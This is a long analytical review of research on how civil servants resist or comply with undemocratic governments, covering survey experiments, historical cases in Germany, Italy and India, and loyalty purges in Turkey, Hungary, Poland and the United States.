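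In *The Organizational Dynamics of Bureaucratic Resistance to Undemocratic Pressures*, Costa Silveira, Lotta and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,481 Brazilian federal officials, who each made six evaluations. The researchers varied the support of colleagues and professional associations, the agency's expertise, and the channels for raising concerns. Officials were more willing to resist openly when they had the support of colleagues or professional associations, or a credible channel for raising concerns. They were less willing to resist silently when colleagues disagreed with them, perhaps because those colleagues might notice a delay and report it.

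These results support measures that make open objection safer, such as a trustworthy ombudsman. Sharon Gilad, who worked on the Israeli study, warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that authoritarian populists take over merit-based bureaucracies by undermining or co-opting unions, professional associations and oversight bodies. The results suggest that a leader who did this could make officials less willing to resist without dismissing any of them.

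The researchers sent 296,048 invitations, but fewer than one official in a hundred completed the survey, so even this large sample may not represent officials as a whole. Randomisation makes the comparisons fair among those who answered, but those who didn't may care less about what colleagues think, or may be more afraid. The survey also began in 2023, after Bolsonaro had left office. Officials could speak more freely about resisting a president like him, but they could also exaggerate their courage without risk.

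Silveira (2024), in *Navigating Challenging Settings*, found that support from colleagues and professional associations increased dissent among 339 staff of Brazil's environmental and indigenous agencies, though responses to an association's support varied. The associations had helped publicise the survey, so respondents probably thought better of them than the average official does.

Geys, van Luttervelt and colleagues, in *Does Bureaucracy Strike Back*, ran randomised survey experiments with Norwegian central government officials. Faced with democratic backsliding, the officials expressed less loyalty to the government and more willingness to sabotage its wishes, voice concerns and consider leaving. They became more inclined, not less, to voice concerns or consider leaving when their manager wanted to comply with the government.

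In *A Bulwark of Democracy*, a later version of the study, American officials were also more inclined to leave if their manager wanted to comply, but they were less inclined to tell that manager about their concerns. The paper concludes that managers who stress democratic values can protect democracy. That is plausible, partly because fewer staff would leave. But if Norwegian staff speak up less under such a manager, they may trust her to object for them. An agency with quiet staff is therefore not necessarily compliant, but it becomes vulnerable if the government replaces the manager.

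Managers in the 2017 Brazilian survey were more willing than other staff to object or quit, and less willing to sabotage. They can speak directly to policymakers, whereas a junior official may be able to resist only by withholding work. But Brazilian managers can lose their managerial posts even if they have tenure.

### The gap between intention and conduct

Guedes-Neto and Peters found that officials were very willing to sabotage antidemocratic policies. But in *Experimentos de survey na administração pública brasileira*, a guide to survey experiments, Guedes-Neto (2026) writes that such officials may be rarer in daily work, where resistance, unlike a survey answer, could put their jobs at risk. Survey experiments also tend to produce larger effects than those seen in ordinary life, where people receive many competing messages.

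Brazil allows a rough comparison between what officials said they would do and what they did. In 2017 many of the surveyed officials said they would often resist in secret. Bolsonaro took office in 2019 and soon began pressing the environmental agencies to abandon their missions. For *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance*, Bersch and Lotta interviewed more than 100 public officials and found that staff resisted at first. Bolsonaro then changed his methods and came to dominate many key sectors of the bureaucracy, even though officials were recruited competitively and had tenure.

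The comparison is mostly between different people in different agencies, so it does not prove that the survey respondents overstated their willingness to resist. Many may have meant what they said and then found that resisting made little difference. A survey records what officials say they would do first, but a leader can respond, and the officials then have to choose again in a worse position. Silveira's interviewees likewise adjusted what they attempted as political constraints and opportunities changed.

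Some officials act at personal risk. For *Ethical transgressions and moral courage in bureaucracies under pressure*, Kucinskas and Silveira interviewed 82 Brazilian and 79 American civil servants about principled acts under Bolsonaro and Trump. They found that supportive professional cultures helped officials take such action. This finding agrees with the conjoint experiment and is based on real events, although the interviewees were describing their own conduct.

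Administrative records don't rely on officials' descriptions of themselves, but they rarely reveal motives. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu followed American procurement officers through changes of president. When an officer's politics did not match the president's, cost overruns on contracts were on average 8 percent higher than the mean overrun. The researchers attribute this to lower morale. Overspending on these ordinary government contracts did not protect the constitution, so political disagreement can make officials work less well without making them an effective check on unlawful orders.

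Researchers have followed up only one intention in any detail, the intention to leave. In May 2024, fifteen months after the Israeli survey, Alon-Barkat and colleagues contacted the 50 officials who had given their email addresses, and 43 replied. Seven of the ten who had expressed a high intention to leave had left or actively looked for outside work, compared with five of the 21 who had expressed a low intention. The numbers are tiny and include people who were only looking, but intentions did predict behaviour to some extent. One respondent wrote that many good officials had left and those who stayed were "the minister's yes-men".

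### What happens when the opponents leave

Career officials seldom resign because they disagree with an ordinary new government. Alon-Barkat and colleagues suggest that they are more likely to do so when a government attacks democracy, because they fear becoming accomplices in harming the public they meant to serve. If the officials who see a threat to democracy leave first, the civil service gradually loses the people most likely to resist, even without a purge.

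The Israeli figures suggest that this would happen slowly. Suppose half of a ministry's 1,000 officials see a serious threat. If 36 percent of them and 20 percent of the others leave, 320 worried officials and 400 others remain. The worried share has fallen only from 50 to 44 percent, even though more than a quarter of the staff have gone.

Recruitment matters more. If the government fills all 280 vacancies with people who share its views, only 32 percent of the staff will be worried. If it recruits from the same mix of people as before, 46 percent will be. Selective exit therefore does the most damage when the leader also controls hiring, or when worried people stop applying for government jobs.

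The 2017 Brazilian survey suggests that resignations would reduce secret resistance proportionally more than open objection. Of those who said they would often quit rather than implement a harmful policy, 79 percent would also try to talk management out of it and 11 percent would sabotage it. Among those who would stay, the figures were 56 percent and 3 percent. The sabotage figures must rest on a stricter measure than the earlier ones, since about 12 percent of all respondents said they would often use all four secret methods. If everyone who said they would quit did so, the share of officials willing to object would fall from about 64 to 56 percent, while the share willing to sabotage would fall by almost half, from about 6 to 3 percent.

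Schuster and colleagues conclude that a highly motivated civil service can resist a bad government in the short run but is likely to weaken as its most committed members leave. Their departure may also hurt the government if it cannot replace their expertise. Alon-Barkat and colleagues think worried officials might be more willing to stay and resist if coworkers and people outside government told them their work still mattered. Nobody has yet tested whether such encouragement keeps officials in their jobs.

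## When officials obey, and what comparisons across countries show

Germany, Italy and India each had a career civil service with some job protection when an executive there overrode legal limits, and most of the officials carried out their orders. These cases are a harder test than surveys, in which officials answer questions about orders they may never receive.

### Germany in 1933

The German civil service obstructed Kapp in 1920 but did little to obstruct Hitler in 1933. Bastian Strobel and Sylvia Veit examine the reasons in a chapter of Bauer, Peters and colleagues' *Democratic Backsliding and Public Administration* (2021). Almost all of the Kaiser's officials had stayed in their jobs after 1918, and many never accepted government by parliament. When Chancellor Heinrich Brüning began ruling by emergency decree in 1930, many welcomed the change, partly because it gave ministries more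 influence over new laws. They turned against him when he cut their pay. Many joined strikes, although they had no right to, and some refused to implement the cuts, so they were evidently able to resist a government.

Hitler also had the legal authority that Kapp had lacked, and in March 1933 the Enabling Act gave his cabinet the power to make laws, even ones that violated the constitution. On 7 April the cabinet used this power to issue the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. Its first section let the government remove officials even where existing law gave no grounds for doing so. The main provisions were:

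| Section | Officials affected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Those who had joined since November 1918 without the usual training | Dismissal |
| 3 | Those of "non-Aryan" descent, except front-line veterans, officials in post since August 1914, and those whose father or son had died in the war | Retirement |
| 4 | Those whose past politics cast doubt on their support for the "national state" | Dismissal, usually with a reduced pension |
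| 5 | Anyone, if the service needed it | Transfer, even to a lower post |
| 6 | Anyone, to simplify the administration | Early retirement |

The highest authority in each national or state administration made the decision, and nobody could appeal it in court. A regulation of 11 April counted anyone with a Jewish grandparent as non-Aryan. Officials filled in questionnaires about themselves, and colleagues in the personnel offices processed the answers.

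The law looked much like a civil service reform. Its title described a return to professionalism, and section 2 removed people who had been hired without the required qualifications. An official who despised patronage could apply that section with a clear conscience. At the economics ministry, the minister assigned Fritz von Massenbach, a career official with no ties to the Nazis, to purge the staff. According to Strobel and Veit, he did it willingly and used it to settle old scores.

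The Nazi government sometimes replaced very few officials below the top ranks. In the national finance administration, it replaced 1,732 of 73,000, or 2.4 percent, between January 1933 and August 1934. Turnover was much higher at the top. Only 16 of the 68 most senior ministry officials in 1927 held a similar position in 1934, although seven years of ordinary turnover must explain part of that. Nearly half of the top officials in 1934 belonged to the Nazi party, and 90 percent did in 1944. But 81 of the 99 top officials in 1934 were new to that level, so the membership figures are better evidence of whom the regime promoted than of whether older officials changed their minds.

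Officials resisted Hitler when he threatened the civil service itself. A 1937 law let the government remove officials who acted against Nazi ideology, and colleagues of the accused delayed transferring files to prolong the proceedings. This worked fairly well until the Reichstag abolished civil servants' remaining rights in April 1942. Resistance to other policies came from scattered individuals, such as a few railway officials who refused to transport people to concentration camps. A group of diplomats warned foreign governments of Hitler's plans for war, but by the end of 1939 the foreign minister had retired or transferred them.

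Strobel and Veit conclude that merit hiring does not protect a democracy if officials are not committed to democratic values. They think the Weimar Republic should have replaced more of the monarchists and put competent democrats in the leading posts. That might have helped, but it would have given later governments a precedent for choosing officials by their convictions. In July 1932, six months before Hitler came to power, Chancellor Franz von Papen took over Prussia's government and removed many of its republican officials.

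### Italy under Mussolini

Mussolini also took office legally, when the king appointed him in October 1922. He kept most of the career officials he found. Many of the prefects, who ran the provinces for the interior ministry, had already tolerated fascist attacks on socialists. A law of December 1925 let the government dismiss officials whose conduct, even outside work, was incompatible with its political line, but the government rarely needed to use it. In January 1927 Mussolini told the prefects that they, not the local party leaders, held the highest authority in their provinces. Arturo Bocchini, who ran his police from 1926 to 1940, was a career prefect. Hitler trusted the old ministries less and created eleven new ones, plus eleven agencies that answered directly to him.

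Italian university professors were state employees, and in 1931 the government required them to swear loyalty to the fascist regime. About a dozen out of some 1,200 refused and lost their posts. This is one of the few episodes in which historians can count both those who refused and those who complied. But the oath is a poor measure of agreement, because the Communist party and the Vatican both advised sympathetic professors to swear and keep their chairs. Each professor could reasonably think that students were better off if he stayed, but together the professors who swore isolated the few who refused.

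In August 1938 Italy's interior ministry ordered a census of Jews, and municipal clerks across the country collected the forms. The main racial laws came in the following months, so in August the census looked like a statistical exercise. After the German occupation began in 1943, German and Italian police used such records to find people for deportation. The clerks could hardly have foreseen this in 1938, and by 1943 it was too late to withhold the information.

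### India's Emergency

On 12 June 1975 a judge found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and annulled her election to parliament. Late on 25 June she had the president sign a proclamation of emergency. The cabinet approved it only the next morning, and the cabinet secretary, India's most senior civil servant, had no part in preparing it. The government then censored the press and detained more than 100,000 people without trial or under emergency regulations.

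Gandhi lost the March 1977 election. Her successors appointed a commission under J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice, to investigate abuses during the Emergency. It took evidence from many of the officials involved and published three reports in 1978.

The commission described how Delhi's electricity undertaking cut power to newspapers on the night of 25 June after the city's lieutenant governor told it to do so orally. South Korean officials failed to carry out a similar order in 2024. In India, a magistrate had to approve each detention order and was supposed to consider each case. In practice, magistrates in Delhi signed orders on grounds that the police supplied, and the police could tell themselves that a magistrate had approved the arrest. Officials sometimes backdated the paperwork.

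Officials often did more than India's central government had asked. It set a target of about 4.3 million sterilisations for 1976–77, and the states carried out more than 8 million. Several state governments had raised their own targets, and in Uttar Pradesh officials who missed them risked losing their pay or their jobs. The pressure often came from the prime minister's son Sanjay, who held no government office and so had no legal authority to give orders.

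India's constitution protected civil servants from dismissal without an inquiry, but the government could still punish them by transferring them to remote posts at short notice. During the Emergency it also retired thousands early. In 1975 the Central Bureau of Investigation opened cases against four officials who were gathering information for a parliamentary answer about Sanjay Gandhi's car company. The Shah Commission concluded that self-preservation had become the only motive for many officials, and a number of them admitted this.

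These admissions should be read with some caution. Gandhi's opponents had set up the commission, she refused to testify on oath, and officials facing possible prosecution had good reason to say they had acted out of fear even if they had acted out of ambition or agreement. Officials also turned out to have little reason to fear later punishment. Gandhi won the election of January 1980, the prosecutions collapsed, and a police officer whom the commission had criticised became head of Delhi's force.

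### Legality, fear and agreement

In the earlier model, legal authority lowers both the moral burden of obeying (m) and the chance of later punishment (q). In April 1976, India's Supreme Court held that detainees could not challenge their detention while the Emergency lasted, so even an official with doubts could cite the country's highest court. Dividing up a task also lowers m for each person involved.

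Small steps work differently, because the official compares each new order with the previous one. Suppose an official will accept any order that goes up to 10 percent further than the last. After eight orders that each go the full 10 percent further, the government is doing more than twice what it did at the start (1.1^8 = 2.14), although the official would have refused a single jump of that size.

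Fear cannot fully explain why German officials obeyed, since many had put their hopes in the Nazis before Hitler had any power over their jobs. When officials agree with a leader's aims, m can be negative, meaning that refusing troubles their conscience more than obeying does. Legality explains less of the obedience in India, where officials took instructions from a man who held no office. Stronger protection against dismissal and transfer would probably have helped frightened Indian magistrates, but it would have done little about German officials who wanted an authoritarian government.

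### Rulemaking in the Philippines

Iñaqui Mangahas doubts that agencies resist autocratic leaders as much as scholars suppose. The law review article *Autocracy via Technocracy* (Mangahas 2026) examines two rules that Philippine agencies issued under presidents who were weakening democracy.

President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo declared a state of emergency in February 2006. A week later, the National Telecommunications Commission banned broadcasts that tended to incite rebellion or sedition. It reused the wording of a 1989 rule, which an earlier commission had written during a coup attempt and repealed within the month. It also had the broadcasters' association define "rebellious" news, which allowed the commission's chairman to call the ban self-regulation. Journalists sued, but the courts rejected the case on procedural grounds, the last in 2015, without ruling on press freedom.

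The Securities and Exchange Commission issued the second rule in 2018, under President Rodrigo Duterte. The rule made non-profit organisations disclose their funders, beneficiaries and planned activities, and let the commission share the information with the police. The government presented it as a measure against money laundering, and the Asian Development Bank provided technical help. Mangahas infers from the timing that the rule's real purpose was to watch groups that Duterte associated with communist rebels. Staff who worked on it might have sincerely believed that it was only meant to prevent money laundering.

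Rules of this kind suit a leader who wants to avoid resistance. One rule binds everybody at once. Philippine agencies have to consult the public only "as far as practicable" before making one. Private companies then do much of the enforcement, since a nervous broadcaster will censor itself, so far fewer officials have to carry out the order than a campaign of arrests would require.

Mangahas predicts which agencies will resist by giving each one two scores between 0 and 1, one for authority and one for incentive. The authority score depends on whether the constitution grants the agency's power to make rules, how narrow that power is, and how far the agency stands from the president. The incentive score depends on the agency head's protection from removal, length of term and required qualifications, and on the agency's control of its budget. Agencies that score high on both are "resistive"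 and those that score low on both are "docile". Four of the twelve agencies are resistive, including the election commission and the ombudsman. The telecommunications commission is docile, with scores of 0.17 for authority and 0.25 for incentive.

That result fits what the commission did in 2006, but the test is weak. Mangahas chose two rules that agencies had agreed to issue and gives no example of a resistive agency refusing one. The Securities and Exchange Commission counts as having a high incentive to resist, yet it issued the 2018 rule. Its incentive score of 0.625 is the median of the twelve, and it counts as high only because the article rounds the median down to 0.62. The incentive scores also describe agency heads, who are appointees, so they do not reflect the courage of career staff.

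Mangahas acknowledges that the model leaves out political loyalty and patronage, and concludes that bureaucratic resistance "is not a myth". Technical expertise and a formal rulemaking procedure did not stop either president, but two cases are too few to establish how often agencies comply.

### Counting attacks and resistance

A fairer count would include the attacks that officials ignored as well as those they resisted. Democratic Erosion, an academic consortium, lists 22,507 events in 152 countries between 2000 and 2023, including signs of democratic decline and acts of resistance. *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (Friesen and Riedl 2025) builds on an earlier version of this list to link each attack to the response it met. Its Democratic Attacks and Resistance Events dataset covers 1,170 attacks in 14 countries, including Hungary, Turkey, Brazil and South Korea.

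For each attack, coders recorded who started it, what it targeted, how severe it was and how it ended. They also rated the resistance of nine groups, including courts, legislatures, officials and civil society organisations, from 0 (none) to 5 (maximum). Governments fully carried out 70.6 percent of the attacks and partly carried out 18.1 percent, while opponents blocked or reversed 11.2 percent.

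Friesen and Riedl turned these outcomes into a blocking score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and estimated how it changed with each group's resistance. Going from no resistance to the maximum raised the score by 0.524 for courts, 0.323 for officials, 0.279 for legislatures, 0.173 for domestic civil society and 0.088 for citizens' protests. Among the 114 most severe attacks, only resistance by courts and officials had a statistically significant effect.

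But officials seldom resisted. How often they did, and how much effect it had, depended on the ruling party's strength in the legislature. The table gives the gains in points on a blocking score from 0 to 100.

| Ruling party's position | Attacks that officials resisted | Gain from full resistance by officials | Attacks that courts resisted | Gain from full resistance by courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
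| Minority | 12% | 41 | 27% | 66 |
| Majority | 6% | 36 | 14% | 45 |
| Supermajority | 5% | 22 | 5% | 35 |

Multiplying the frequency of resistance by the gain from it gives a rough ceiling on what resistance added across all attacks. For officials, the ceiling is about 5 points under a minority government and 1 point under a supermajority. For courts, it falls from 18 points to less than 2. Friesen and Riedl describe institutional resistance under a supermajority as nearly neutralised. For officials, this is mainly because they rarely resisted. When they resisted fully, it still made a noticeable difference. A party with two thirds of the seats can often change the constitution to make its orders lawful.

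Judging by the dataset's percentages, officials resisted about 75 of all the attacks, or between 6 and 7 percent. Ministries and departments led 23.1 percent, so the bureaucracy is recorded as attacking more than three times as often as resisting. The dataset groups ministers with their departments, however, so some of those attacks were ministers' decisions. Officials were most likely to resist attacks on the bureaucracy's own independence, much as German officials had protected their colleagues after 1937.

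The estimates for officials are less reliable than they appear. The dataset counts soldiers who refuse orders as part of the bureaucracy, although a general who rejects a coup can do far more than a clerk who objects to a circular. The supermajority figure is based on about 22 cases of resistance. Coders worked from news and human rights reports, which rarely cover deliberate delays by officials, and they may have rated resistance as stronger when they knew it had succeeded. Officials may also resist mainly when they expect to win. Riedl's later brief for Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung extends the dataset to 28 cases but gives no separate figures for officials.

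### Merit bureaucracy and democratic survival

Other researchers compare countries over long periods and generally find that democracies with better bureaucracies last longer. The proposed explanations, however, often have nothing to do with officials refusing orders.

Cornell and Lapuente (2014), in *Meritocratic administration and democratic stability*, argue that patronage raises the stakes of elections. If thousands of officials will lose their jobs when the government loses, the government has more reason to stay in power by any means, and its opponents have more reason to act first. Merit hiring lowers the stakes for both sides, and would do so even if every official obeyed every order.

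Andersen and Krishnarajan (2018), in *Economic Crisis, Bureaucratic Quality and Democratic Breakdown*, study democracies from 1903 to 2010. They find that economic crises raise the risk of democratic breakdown less where the bureaucracy is more rigorous and impartial. Countries with better bureaucracies did not have shorter crises, but they had fewer anti-government protests during them. They contrast South Korea, where competent financial officials helped President Kim Dae-jung deal with failing banks after 1997, with Ecuador, where a politicised administration handled a banking crisis badly and junior officers overthrew the president in 2000. In this account, officials protect democracy by carrying out the government's policies well.

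Newer studies deal more directly with executive aggrandizement. Kelemen and Knutsen (2026), in *State Institutions at the Forefront of Democratic Resilience*, summarise a 2025 study by Andersen, Knutsen and Skaaning that uses data going back to 1789. The study distinguishes administrative capacity (merit hiring, impartiality, low corruption and predictable enforcement of laws) from coercive capacity (control of territory and the size of the military). High administrative capacity was associated with a lower risk that elected leaders would dismantle democracy, but not with a lower risk of coups and other breakdowns from outside the government. Coercive capacity was not associated with a lower risk of either. The 2026 brief describes the main result as statistically significant and robust but gives no figure for its size. Andersen and Doucette's *State First* (2020) likewise finds that impartial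 administration does more for democracy than control of territory does.

The difference between the two kinds of breakdown suggests that administrative capacity is not only a sign of wealth and general stability, because then it should also go with fewer coups. A civil service that will not bend the rules for an elected leader could explain the pattern in the study, but so could the lower electoral stakes that Cornell and Lapuente describe, at least in part.

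### Rich countries and missing attacks

Good bureaucracies are concentrated in rich, stable countries, which have many other advantages. Andersen and Krishnarajan give the example of Argentina and present-day Germany, which differ in far more than their civil services. They deal with this by comparing each country with itself at different times, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as geography or colonial history. But if a country becomes richer, less polarised and better administered in the same decades, the method cannot fully separate the effects of the three changes. Countries whose democracy never broke down, including many with the best bureaucracies, also add no information to this type of model.

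Cause and effect may also run the other way. A leader who plans to stay in power may begin by filling ministries with supporters, in which case the decline in administrative quality is an early part of the breakdown. The experts who rate past bureaucracies also usually know the outcome, which may influence their ratings.

van Lit (2026), in *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, tries to get closer to cause and effect by matching 50 episodes in which elected leaders weakened democracy with similar countries where this did not happen. The study tests 21 factors one at a time. Lower ideological polarisation consistently made an episode less likely to begin, while no single formal institution had a comparable effect, not even independent courts. Merit hiring was not among the 21 factors. The result is still a warning against expecting much from one institution, although an effect would have to be fairly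 large to show up in 50 episodes.

Van Lit also points out that some democracies look resilient only because nobody has tried to undermine them. It is just as possible to underestimate officials' resistance, because a leader who expects them to refuse may never give the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two leaders each consider 100 attacks on democracy. The first has an obedient civil service and launches all 100, of which officials stop one. The second has a stubborn civil service, so he drops 60 of his plans and launches the 40 he thinks officials will accept, and they again stop one. A dataset of attacks would show officials stopping 1 percent in the first country and 2.5 percent in the second, even though the second civil service prevented 61 of the 100 attacks its leader considered.

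To measure this deterrent effect, researchers would need to know about orders that leaders considered and then abandoned. Nixon recorded his conversations, but most leaders leave no such evidence.

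## Loyalty purges

A leader who expects officials to refuse his orders can give up his plans or replace the officials. A loyalty purge removes people because the leader suspects them of disloyalty, regardless of their conduct or the quality of their work. It gets rid of known resisters, frightens the people who remain and opens posts for supporters.

A hypothetical ministry of 1,000 people shows how much each effect contributes. One official in ten would refuse a particular unlawful order, which has to pass through ten offices, as in the earlier example. The leader can't know who would refuse, so he uses rumours, party records and old social media posts to decide whom to dismiss. He dismisses 60 of the 100 who would refuse and 90 of the 900 who would obey.

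| Stage | Officials who would refuse | Chance that the order gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Before the purge | 100 of 1,000 | 35% |
| After the dismissals | 40 of 850 | 62% |
| Half of the remaining resisters become too frightened to refuse | 20 of 850 | 79% |
| Loyalists fill the 150 empty posts | 20 of 1,000 | 82% |

In this example, frightening 20 people helps the leader far more than hiring 150 loyalists. The result depends on the invented numbers, but it explains why a fairly small purge can be worthwhile. The Nazi purge of the finance administration was also small, although many officials there already agreed with the government.

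More than half of the people the leader dismissed would have obeyed him. Such mistakes can weaken the effect of fear, because obeying gives people little protection if the leader dismisses them almost at random. Here obedience was still clearly safer, since 60 percent of resisters lost their jobs, compared with 10 percent of the others.

### The steps of a purge

The leader first has to identify suspects. He can find some through open refusals and signed complaints, and may suspect others because of membership lists or family ties. He then needs a legal way to remove them. Dismissal for cause is slow and requires evidence against each person, so governments that purge on a large scale usually change the rules or claim they don't apply.

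The executive also has to fill the vacant posts, at least with acting officials, and keep courts and appeal boards from quickly reinstating the people he dismissed. An official who wins an appeal after three years may receive compensation, but someone else will have carried out the order long before then.

### Turkey after the coup attempt

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States. Many of these followers had found jobs in the state over several decades. The purge that followed reached far beyond the officials who had joined the plot, whom any government would have had good reason to remove.

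The cabinet declared a state of emergency within days and began to issue decrees with the force of law. Attached lists named the people to dismiss. One decree, on 1 September 2016, removed about 50,000 people, more than half of them from the education ministry. The legal test was membership of, or connection or contact with, a terrorist organisation or a group that the National Security Council considered a threat, so officials could meet it without having done anything in July.

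The authorities looked for suspects among users of the encrypted messaging app ByLock, account holders at a bank linked to Gülen, and members of certain unions. The decrees also removed academics at state universities who had signed a petition in January 2016, six months before the coup attempt, against military operations in Kurdish towns. Many of these academics were on the secular left, politically distant from Gülen's movement.

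In two years, the decrees removed about 125,000 people from public service, including soldiers and police, or roughly 4 percent of public employees. Those dismissed were also banned from public employment for life and lost their passports. The official gazette printed their names, so private employers could look them up. In the earlier model, these penalties make L, the loss a leader can inflict on an official, extremely high.

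For months, those dismissed had nowhere to appeal. The Constitutional Court decided in October 2016 that it could not review emergency decrees, and administrative courts also declined jurisdiction. In January 2017 the government created a commission of seven members, five of whom the executive chose directly. It decided cases from files, without hearings, and issued its first decisions in December 2017. By January 2023 it had decided 127,292 applications, including some from closed organisations, and accepted 17,960 (14 percent). Even an error rate of 14 percent would mean many thousands of wrongful dismissals, and the commission, which the government had largely appointed, had little reason to overstate the rate.

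The state of emergency ended in July 2018, but parliament let the authorities keep dismissing people on the same ground for another three years, and later extended this power by a year.

### Hungary and Poland

Hungary's Fidesz party won two thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010, so it could change the law without other parties' votes. From July, a new statute let ministries and government agencies dismiss officials with two months' notice and no stated reason. Parliament extended the rule to other civil servants from January 2011. It also imposed a 98 percent tax on public employees' severance pay above a threshold, which made losing a job more expensive.

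One of those dismissed, in September 2010, was an official with inspection duties. In *K.M.C. v. Hungary* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights held that Hungary had violated her right of access to a court, because although she could formally sue, she couldn't contest the reasons for her dismissal without being given any.

In February 2011, Hungary's Constitutional Court had struck down the rule that let employers dismiss officials without giving reasons, but the ruling took effect only on 31 May. Employers could use the rule for another three months, and the ruling did not help K.M.C. Parliament then allowed dismissal when a superior had lost confidence in an official, for example because the official lacked professional loyalty. Employers now had to give reasons, which a court could examine, but "loss of confidence" is a much looser standard than misconduct.

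Poland's Law and Justice party concentrated on senior posts. A law that took effect in January 2016 abolished open competitions for about 1,600 of them, including the directors of ministry departments and their deputies. Ministries could appoint people directly and recall them at any time. The contracts of officials already in these posts expired after 30 days unless they received new terms, so ministries could remove them without dismissing them.

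These posts made up little more than 1 percent of a civil service of about 120,000. But a department director decides who drafts an instruction and can take the work away from an official who objects. Officials are also more willing to resist when their supervisors support them, and a leader who controls the directors can remove much of that support without replacing anyone in the other 99 percent.

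| | Turkey, 2016–18 | Hungary, 2010–11 | Poland, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Emergency decrees naming individuals | Dismissal on notice without reasons | Expiry of contracts, then direct appointment |
| Officials exposed | All public employees | Government officials, then other civil servants | About 1,600 senior officials |
| Main obstacle to appeal | No forum at first, then a commission that took years | No reasons to contest | The power to recall appointees at any time |

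Turkey punished people individually and publicly, while Hungary's rule threatened every official equally and so could frighten even those who were never dismissed. The number of dismissals is therefore a poor measure of the rule's effect.

Earlier Polish governments had also replaced many senior officials, often by reorganising departments or making acting appointments. When Law and Justice lost office in 2023, its opponents inherited the power to appoint and recall directors. A government that weakens job protection also makes its own loyalists easier to dismiss after the next election.

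### Dismissal under Article II

Since 1912, Congress has allowed US agencies to dismiss career employees only for a reason that will "promote the efficiency of" the service, after notice and a chance to respond. Congress has not passed a law authorizing a purge, but the Trump administration argues that the Constitution overrides the protection against dismissal for some of these employees. Article II gives "the executive Power" to the president. The administration argues that officials who exercise that power do so on the president's behalf, so Congress can't prevent him from removing them at will.

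The theory depends on three constitutional categories of federal personnel. Principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, answer directly to the president. Inferior officers exercise significant legal authority under a principal officer's supervision, and most lawyers put federal prosecutors and immigration judges in this group. Everyone else is an employee. The administration has mainly argued about inferior officers, but the boundary between them and employees is uncertain.

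Most of the federal employees who left in 2025 took resignation offers, retired or lost their jobs in general cuts. Those departures were not a loyalty purge. The Article II dismissals are closer to one, because the dismissal letters gave no reason related to the employee's work.

Maurene Comey had been a federal prosecutor in Manhattan for almost ten years when the Justice Department dismissed her by email on 16 July 2025. Her supervisors had rated her outstanding that April, and the day before her dismissal they had asked her to lead a major corruption case. When she asked the head of her office why she had been dismissed, he said he could only tell her that the decision "came from Washington". Her father is James Comey, the former FBI director whom Trump later had prosecuted. Laura Loomer, an activist with influence in the administration, had campaigned for her dismissal and claimed credit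 for it. These details come from Maurene Comey's complaint, which the government did not dispute for the purposes of its first motion.

Nobody has suggested that Comey refused an order. If her account is right, she lost her job because of her family, and obeying orders could not protect her colleagues from similar treatment. They might still have learned to avoid cases and friendships that could attract attention.

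In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Jesse Furman wrote in April 2026 that he had found no case between 1883 and 1978 in which the government removed a career civil servant under Article II alone. The personnel office's list of legal grounds for removal did not include Article II either.

### The appeal board

Dismissed employees normally have to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board before they can go to court. Trump removed two of the board's members, temporarily leaving it without enough members to decide cases (Bednar, 2026, *Maurene Comey's Firing Exposes the Limits of Thunder Basin*). He also removed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals. In December 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington held that he could remove board members at will (excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The Supreme Court declined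 to review the ruling on 30 June 2026.

By then the board had accepted much of the administration's theory. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, report that its two remaining members refused to hear appeals from anyone an agency could describe as an inferior officer. They also report that the board stopped publicly calling itself independent, and that the lawyers who draft its decisions were reclassified and lost their own job protection.

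That decision concerned two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, whom the Justice Department dismissed in February 2025 without giving a reason. Candela (2026), in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*, points out that employees like them could end up with less protection than private employees, who can at least challenge a dismissal based on an illegal reason such as race. Candela, a former Justice Department lawyer, is appealing her own dismissal, so she has a personal interest in the outcome.

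The administration has taken different positions on where these cases belong. When Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), appealed to the board, the government said the board had no jurisdiction over an Article II removal. The government also said that only the board could hear her claim when she sued in federal court. Judge Michael Nachmanoff rejected the second argument in April 2026, and Furman rejected it in Comey's case two weeks later. Both judges reasoned that the statute sends to the board only dismissals made under the statute's own provisions, and the government had relied on the Constitution alone.

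Agencies could probably close this route by citing ordinary statutory grounds as well as Article II. Another route has also become less promising. An appeals court suggested in 2025 that employees might go straight to court if the board no longer worked as Congress intended. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2026 because no party had made the argument, and two justices added that it was also wrong.

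### What Trump v. Slaughter decided

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he did not accuse her of any of these. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction was unconstitutional. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

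Slaughter was a principal officer, and the Court did not decide whether career staff can have job protection, writing that it did not "determine the fate of officials not before us". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the majority did not explicitly address inferior officers, but that its reasoning may affect them and civil service tenure. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors.

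Some of the majority's language favours the administration. The majority wrote that the president may remove "his subordinates" at will, and the Court's official summary quotes James Madison on a chain of dependence that includes "the lowest officers". The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the language was extraordinarily broad, and that the Court had not made an exception for civil service protections.

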